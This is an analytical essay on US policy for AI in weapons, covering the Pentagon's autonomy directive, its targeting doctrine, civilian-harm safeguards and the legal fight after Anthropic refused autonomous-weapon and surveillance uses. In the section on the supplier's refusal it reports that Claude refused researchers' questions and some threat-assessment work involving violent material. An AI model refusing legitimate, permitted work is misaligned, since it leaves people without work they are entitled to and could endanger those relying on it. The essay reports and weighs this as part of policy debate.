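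The memorandum defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". By this definition, a missile system that hits every building on its list is reliable even if one of them is a school, unless its requirements include avoiding schools. The memorandum mentions harm to civilians only once, in its opening paragraph, where it says that AI can help to minimise it. It sets no limit on misidentification, but it orders standard test methods within 120 days, and officials could include a limit in those methods. They have to publish the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never find out whether they included one.

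Britain's Ministry of Defence did not rule out AI in weapons in its 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, but it opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". American policy similarly asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither phrase can become outdated, because the government using the weapon decides what is appropriate. Officials can accept less human involvement if the systems improve and ought to require more if they get worse, but the policies set no numerical threshold for doing so. Overton found that the ministry fails to record civilian harm, so it would also lack the evidence it needs to judge how much involvement is appropriate.

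### Approval from the top

The American phrase comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the current version of a directive that dates from 2012. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. It does not prohibit any particular weapon, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 update told Breaking Defense, a trade publication.

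It is hard to tell how well this review works, or whether it has ever stopped a dangerous weapon. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. After the 2023 update, the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need.

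Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon until early September 2026 to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December. Yearly reviews make sense for software that changes this quickly, but officials could use them to loosen the rules as easily as to tighten them. The Pentagon's current priority is speed. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 seeks faster adoption across the department, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth has also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to start operating by October 2027.

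NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revised Pentagon targeting doctrine that was approved in April 2026 but has not been released. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI and has new material on reducing civilian harm. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The statement and the doctrine could both be true, because the statement describes present practice and the doctrine looks ahead. But a rule based on "appropriate" judgement may not have to change even if that practice does.

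The directive also covers weapons but not the software that proposes targets for them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors updating the existing definitions instead. For civilians, it matters most whether the new wording covers a system like Maven. If it doesn't, a drone that attacks a few vehicles could need careful review by senior officials, while a program that proposes thousands of targets a day would not need their approval.

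### Protective functions in the contract

The Pentagon's 2022 action plan on civilian harm only partly survived the change of administration. Central Command lost its civilian protection jobs even though Congress had written the centre for civilian protection into law.

A government that wants protection to survive cuts like these could build some of it into equipment. A detector already on a drone stays there when the administration changes, although a commander could still switch it off. The government can also require detectors in its contracts without a treaty or agreement about autonomy. If the targeting software turns out worse than expected, the detector gives some civilians another chance of being noticed before a strike.

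The new command's buying rules could make such functions either more or less common. The officials setting it up have promised that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the military buys in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Suppose one drone destroys 90 of 100 targets in an exercise but hits eight of ten mock civilian vehicles, while another destroys 85 targets and hits one. If the judges count only destroyed targets, the drone more dangerous to civilians wins. They could avoid this by including mock civilians in every exercise and disqualifying any drone that hits more than a set number.

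A Pentagon rule that took effect in September 2026 already requires software developers to record which AI models and versions they used to write or test software, and to have people approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule covers how developers write code, so investigators can't use those records to learn which program proposed a target. A similar rule for targeting systems would give them that information, and the Pentagon could no longer say that it cannot determine whether AI played a part in a strike.

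### A supplier's refusal

Suppliers can also set limits. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. In March 2026 Hegseth formally excluded the company from the Pentagon's supply chain as a security risk.

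The Pentagon mainly argued that a model with such restrictions might fail when troops needed it. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, describes the evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

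Commanders can plan around a contract that openly excludes autonomous weapons by buying something else for the job, but unexpected refusals are harder to plan for. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the Pentagon, some of Claude's refusals involved threat assessments and intercepted material describing violence. Such a refusal could endanger civilians if the material contained a warning of danger to them. Anthropic's doubts about reliability are also reasonable, and the Pentagon has published no test that would resolve them.

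The courts disagreed because they considered different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic under a law that requires hostile intent. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a law that, in the majority's view, does not require it. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but thought they did not matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Foretek reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it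 would probably agree.

One advantage of suppliers setting limits is that they may be the first to learn that a model is getting worse, as OpenAI was with GPT-6.1 Astra. But a supplier's limit binds only that supplier. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, so if one company refuses work, another may take it. A company can also drop its limit whenever it likes, and voters have no say.

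Trump's memorandum tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on or materially change it without the government's approval. The ban on unapproved changes is good for civilians, because a supplier can't replace a version that passed its tests with an untested one. The ban on disabling systems is riskier. A supplier that discovers its software has started to classify ambulances as military trucks could only warn the army. The government could reduce this risk by requiring suppliers to report such faults within a day and giving an official outside the chain of command the power to suspend the system.

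In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that companies will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them excluded. A supplier that chose to add a function that refuses a strike when it detects a hospital might now worry about how the Pentagon would see it. It would have little to fear if the government had ordered the function, which is another reason to put it in the specification.

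### The case for flexible rules

An army that faces hundreds of incoming drones may not have time for a person to approve each shot. Drones are thought to cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Ukraine turned to drones because it had fewer conventional weapons than Russia. A government in that position will not easily give up a weapon that its enemy keeps. If it loses the war because it held back, civilians may live under an occupier that shows no restraint.

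Strict rules are also hard to correct. The CCW's members needed more than ten years of talks to agree that experts should draft a text. If they adopted a ban and autonomous weapons later turned out to harm far fewer civilians than soldiers do, changing the ban could take another ten years and one state could block the change, whereas a directive can be changed quickly.

These arguments are strong for weapons that shoot at drones and missiles, where mistakes are less likely to kill civilians and delays might kill them. The ICRC's proposal would restrict such weapons but not prohibit them as long as they are predictable and don't target people. The arguments are weaker for weapons that find and attack people in towns. These weapons may also save an army time, but civilians are much easier to mistake for fighters than for incoming missiles.

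### The case for firm limits

An outsider can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for a person before it attacks, and a software update can quickly change whether it does. This problem, which opponents of a treaty often cite, is worse for flexible rules than for strict ones. With one authentic log, investigators can prove a violation of a rule that no machine may select a person to attack. If the rule instead requires people to exercise appropriate judgement, investigators could have every log and still argue about what was appropriate.

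Flexible rules also tend to fail when civilians need them most. The American directive allows a waiver for urgent military need, and few needs seem more urgent than those in the first days of a war. Staff rushing through a target list, as they were before the assault on Iran, will usually find a reason for an exception if the rule allows one.

Governments can also easily repeal their own policies. Trump's memorandum replaced one that Joe Biden had issued less than two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption. Governments have dropped limits on civilian harm too, including the "near certainty" standard in parts of Somalia and Israel's daily limit in Gaza.

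Treaties last longer, but states can leave them. A state can leave the CCW on a year's notice, though if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over. That clause is valuable because it stops a government from abandoning a limit during a war, but a government can still leave in peacetime. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because they feared Russia.

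### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

A rule can make it easier to restrict an AI system than to allow one. Suppose staff without AI mistakenly attack civilians in 50 of 1,000 strikes a year. A better system can prevent at most those 50 mistakes, so allowing it a year too late leads to at most 50 avoidable mistakes. A worse system can add more than 50. If it makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 strikes, a government that takes a year to restrict it allows 150 additional mistakes. These figures assume that the number of strikes stays the same, but a faster system would probably increase it, which would make a delay in restricting a bad system even more harmful.

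Officials should be able to suspend a system immediately on modest evidence, such as three misidentifications in a month. The suspension could lapse after 30 days unless independent investigators confirm the fault, so that false alarms don't keep a good system out of use for long. Loosening a limit should take longer than suspending a system and require published test results.

The annual review that Trump ordered would be a convenient place to start. Congress could let the Pentagon tighten its limits at any time on its own authority, but require it to submit the test results and wait 90 days before loosening one. Commanders would object that 90 days is a long time in a war. Congress could shorten the wait in an emergency, but only by a public vote.
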